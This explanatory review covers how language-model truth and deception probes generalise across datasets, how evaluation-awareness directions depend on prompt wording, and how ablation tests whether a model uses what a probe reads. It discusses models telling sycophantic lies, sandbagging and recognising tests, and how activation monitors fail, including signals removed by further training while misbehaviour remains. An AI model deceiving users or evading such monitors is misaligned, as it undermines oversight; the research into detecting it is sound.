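An early blog post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, reported optimistic results from training about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat and testing each on 18 datasets. It measured recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%, and the best recovered 92.8% on average. This measure can make transfer look better than it is when a dataset is hard. If the best probe for a two-way question is only 60% accurate, random guessing, at 50%, recovers 83%.

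Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used more varied tests in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked a model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie.

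On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes for the five types of truth transferred well to one another, but these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. The low score on expectation-inverted lies is partly due to the labels, which count true statements as lies, so a probe for literal truth should disagree with them. The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying for lie detection.

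A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. One direction can therefore serve them all, although this doesn't show that it would work on a kind of lie missing from the training data. Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe a would transfer to the domain of another probe b, using a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

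aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Its success isn't surprising, because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It also requires a probe already trained on the new domain, which limits its use for predicting transfer.

Deception probes show a similar gap. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950 using only the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations. Those components therefore contained the information needed to detect deception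 in the other datasets, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction for reading it.

Yoo and Skapars then searched for components that would transfer, still training the probe's weights on role-play alone. When they used the target labels to guide the search, 8 to 15 components were enough to raise the two weaker scores to 0.929 and 0.832. They also searched without target data by having a language model judge how general each component seemed, based on the examples at its two extremes. This raised the insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

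A probe may rank prompts well within each new dataset and still not give a monitor a usable threshold. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probes that detect the intent behind a prompt on each of 29 datasets, after training them on the other 28. On the seven datasets that contain both labels, an MLP probe had an average AUROC of 0.844. When its scores from all seven were pooled, its AUROC fell to 0.747, while a linear probe on averaged activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.845. The MLP's scores evidently shift between datasets, so no single threshold suits them all.

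Researchers haven't settled on a way to make probes transfer between datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes such transfer as challenging and cites evaluations that found truth probes sensitive to paraphrases and typos. Several groups train on many datasets at once, while this paper tries to remove misleading cues from the answers in a single dataset.

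### One concept, many prompts

A probe's direction can depend on how the researcher words the prompts, even when the concept and the task text are fixed. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, showed this for evaluation awareness, which researchers usually look for by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put identical task text inside each. Pairing each test wording with each ordinary wording gave 36 directions per model.

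Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. For different pairs of wordings, the cosine averaged 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). Random directions in the same space would be nearly perpendicular, so the directions from different wordings overlap, but much less than one would expect if there were a single "evaluation direction".

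Noël then scored each direction on 400 separate prompts from either tests or real use. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether such scores rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the wording, and was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs.

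With only four models, we should expect a wide range of correlations. If normally distributed scores were unrelated to size, the correlation would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. But the trend for a given wording was largely the same on separate halves of the 400 prompts, so the choice of test prompts doesn't explain the trend. Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in six Qwen3 models (−0.622 to +0.999) and four OLMo-2 models (−0.843 to +0.995), though most wordings gave a positive trend in both families.

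In the Qwen2.5 experiment, stable differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest arose because the models' ranking changed with the wording. Averaging over many wordings would therefore make the comparison more reliable, while adding test prompts would hardly help.

Two of Noël's controls cast doubt on the scores. In the first, a word-count classifier distinguished the two groups of test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when its labels were shuffled. In the second, Noël took the 204 question pairs released by one of the earlier studies and randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference in activations before averaging, which removes the link with evaluation. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Even a meaningless direction scores well above zero because this score, unlike an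 AUROC averaged over random directions, uses the best of many layers and counts a deviation from 0.5 either way as success. Noël also tried random vectors that changed from layer to layer about as smoothly as the real directions. On the released data, these scored about as high as the sign-reversed directions in half of the comparisons.

These results show that a score from one pair of wordings is a poor basis for comparing models, but not that models can't recognise tests. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine pairs, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

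### Information that the training task doesn't need

A probe that transfers perfectly may still read something that doesn't affect the model's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also made a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe for tense was still 82.8% accurate on a recurrent network trained on this version, compared with 82.9% on one trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

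Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, the two accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial task, the networks had to check whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. Training on the main task does little to remove information a network doesn't need, as long as the network has enough capacity to keep it.

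### Removing a direction

The usual test for use is an ablation, which deletes what the probe reads and measures the effect on the model. For a linear probe with weights w, the researcher divides w by its length to get a unit vector v. While the model runs, the researcher replaces each activation h at the probed layer with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along v, so the original probe gives every input the same score. The later layers compute from h′ as usual, and the researcher records how much the model's own accuracy falls.

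Any change to an activation may harm the model, so the researcher repeats the experiment with random unit vectors as a baseline. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction carries only 1/d of the variance on average, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Random directions that carry about as much variance as v are a fairer baseline.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed many directions instead of one. They used iterative nullspace projection, which means they trained a linear probe, projected out its directions, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They applied it to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 components, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions.

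| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

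Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because it could see the word it had to predict. Removing part-of-speech information lowered this accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries didn't lower it, although a probe could read them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in word accuracy (0.085), but six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

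The random baseline is essential for dependency labels because deleting 738 of 768 directions at random destroys most of BERT's accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, the procedure ran until it had removed everything. Accuracy was 4.7% with either targeted or random removal, so the result doesn't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

BERT's use of phrase boundaries also depends on the layer. With the words hidden, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy. Later layers can rebuild a property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible and removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

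### What a new probe can still read

Many researchers remove only the probe's direction. They take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually survives the removal.

In Jiang's example, a network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read the second copy. The model fails if its later layers read the first copy and is unaffected if they read the second. In both cases y is still available, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model needs y.

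Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that require a running result at every step of a sequence:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
- S₃: how a series of swaps and rotations has arranged three objects.
- Dyck-2: how many brackets are open, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of ten.

The networks were transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also updates a running state. Each had four layers and activations with 128 components, and Jiang trained four copies of each for every task. Jiang then removed the probe's direction from each network's activations and trained a new probe on the result. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on Dyck-2 and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

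Removing that one direction nevertheless reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on Dyck-2, but by at most 4.9% on Parity and S₃. By the usual reasoning, the networks would need bracket depth but not parity, even though a new probe could still read both. However, a separate comparison in the paper gives much larger drops, such as 32% for the transformer on Parity, so the size of the effect is unclear.

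For a property with two labels, removing the direction between the average activations for each label avoids this problem. A new logistic regression on the same data then stays at chance, as in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment on types of reasoning. Jiang's probes are logistic regressions, and their directions usually differ from this one.

Jiang instead removed up to 100 directions, using the same repeated method as Elazar and colleagues. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that some of the networks lost.

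| Task and network | 32 probe directions (%) | 32 random (%) | All probe directions found (%) | Same number, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 51.6 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Parity, Mamba | 36.8 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| S₃, transformer | 49.1 | 0.4 | 96.8 | 3.9 |
| S₃, Mamba | 42.7 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 1.0 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 82.9 | 3.8 | 93.2 | 58.6 |
| Dyck-2, LSTM | 57.1 | 28.1 | 85.7 | 63.1 |

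On Parity and S₃, properties that had looked unnecessary now seemed essential. One Mamba network trained on Parity was an exception. Removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance (51.4%) but didn't reduce the network's accuracy. The network presumably relied on a form of the answer that a linear probe can't read. On Dyck-2, removing 100 random directions did so much damage that only the comparison at 32 directions is informative.

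These results support Jiang's warning more strongly than the claim that the networks need what the probes read. In most of them, the removal was incomplete. For the LSTM on Parity, a new probe was still 85.9% accurate at the end, although the network had lost 96.5% of its above-chance accuracy. The network failed while the information was still present because its remaining layers, unlike a new probe, can't adapt to the altered activations. The probed property was also the answer the network had to give. On Parity and S₃, the removal was mostly at the last layer, where damaging the answer is almost certain to damage the output. Properties that may or may not contribute to an answer, such as tense or the truth of a premise, would be a harder test.

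Jiang repeated the experiment on two pretrained language models after training them further on these tasks. Removing up to 256 of 768 directions reduced above-chance accuracy on Parity by 71% for Pythia-160M and 89% for Mamba-130M, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. The probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across Parity and Dyck-2.

Removing a single direction did the most harm at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. On Dyck-2, Mamba's probe was most accurate at layer 23, where removing the direction lowered performance by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 46 at layer 19. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy could therefore hide how much a model depends on a direction a few layers earlier.

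### Should use be the standard?

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on probes to pinpoint the information behind a model's decisions. That is surely right for explanations of behaviour. If someone claims that a model gave a false answer because its activations encoded what the user wanted to hear, a probe that detects the user's wishes isn't enough evidence. Changing the part of the activation that the probe reads should also change the answer.

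The same researchers accept that probing can show what information a network's sentence vectors contain, however it got there, when another system will use those vectors. Belinkov likewise recommends interventions for studies that aim to measure whether a model uses the information, but not for every study. A monitor is similar to such a system because it reads activations for its own purpose, so its developers should worry about whether the readout transfers before they worry about whether the model uses it.

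Requiring evidence of use before saying that a model "represents" a property would also be too strict, at least with current tests. An ablation tests particular layers on a particular task, and it usually removes only linear information. A model may use a property in one task but not in another.

The best direction for reading a property isn't always the best one for changing behaviour. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its preference for correct over incorrect answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one domain increased this preference by an average of 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. The general direction, which read truth well in every domain, reduced it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. The evidence is limited because the effects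 are small, the questions tested only factual knowledge, and the general direction also reflects sycophancy.

Developers of monitors still have a practical reason to care whether a model uses the signal that a monitor reads. If the model can misbehave without the signal, further training can remove the signal and leave the misbehaviour. This happened to the word-count detector in the HACKTRACE experiments.
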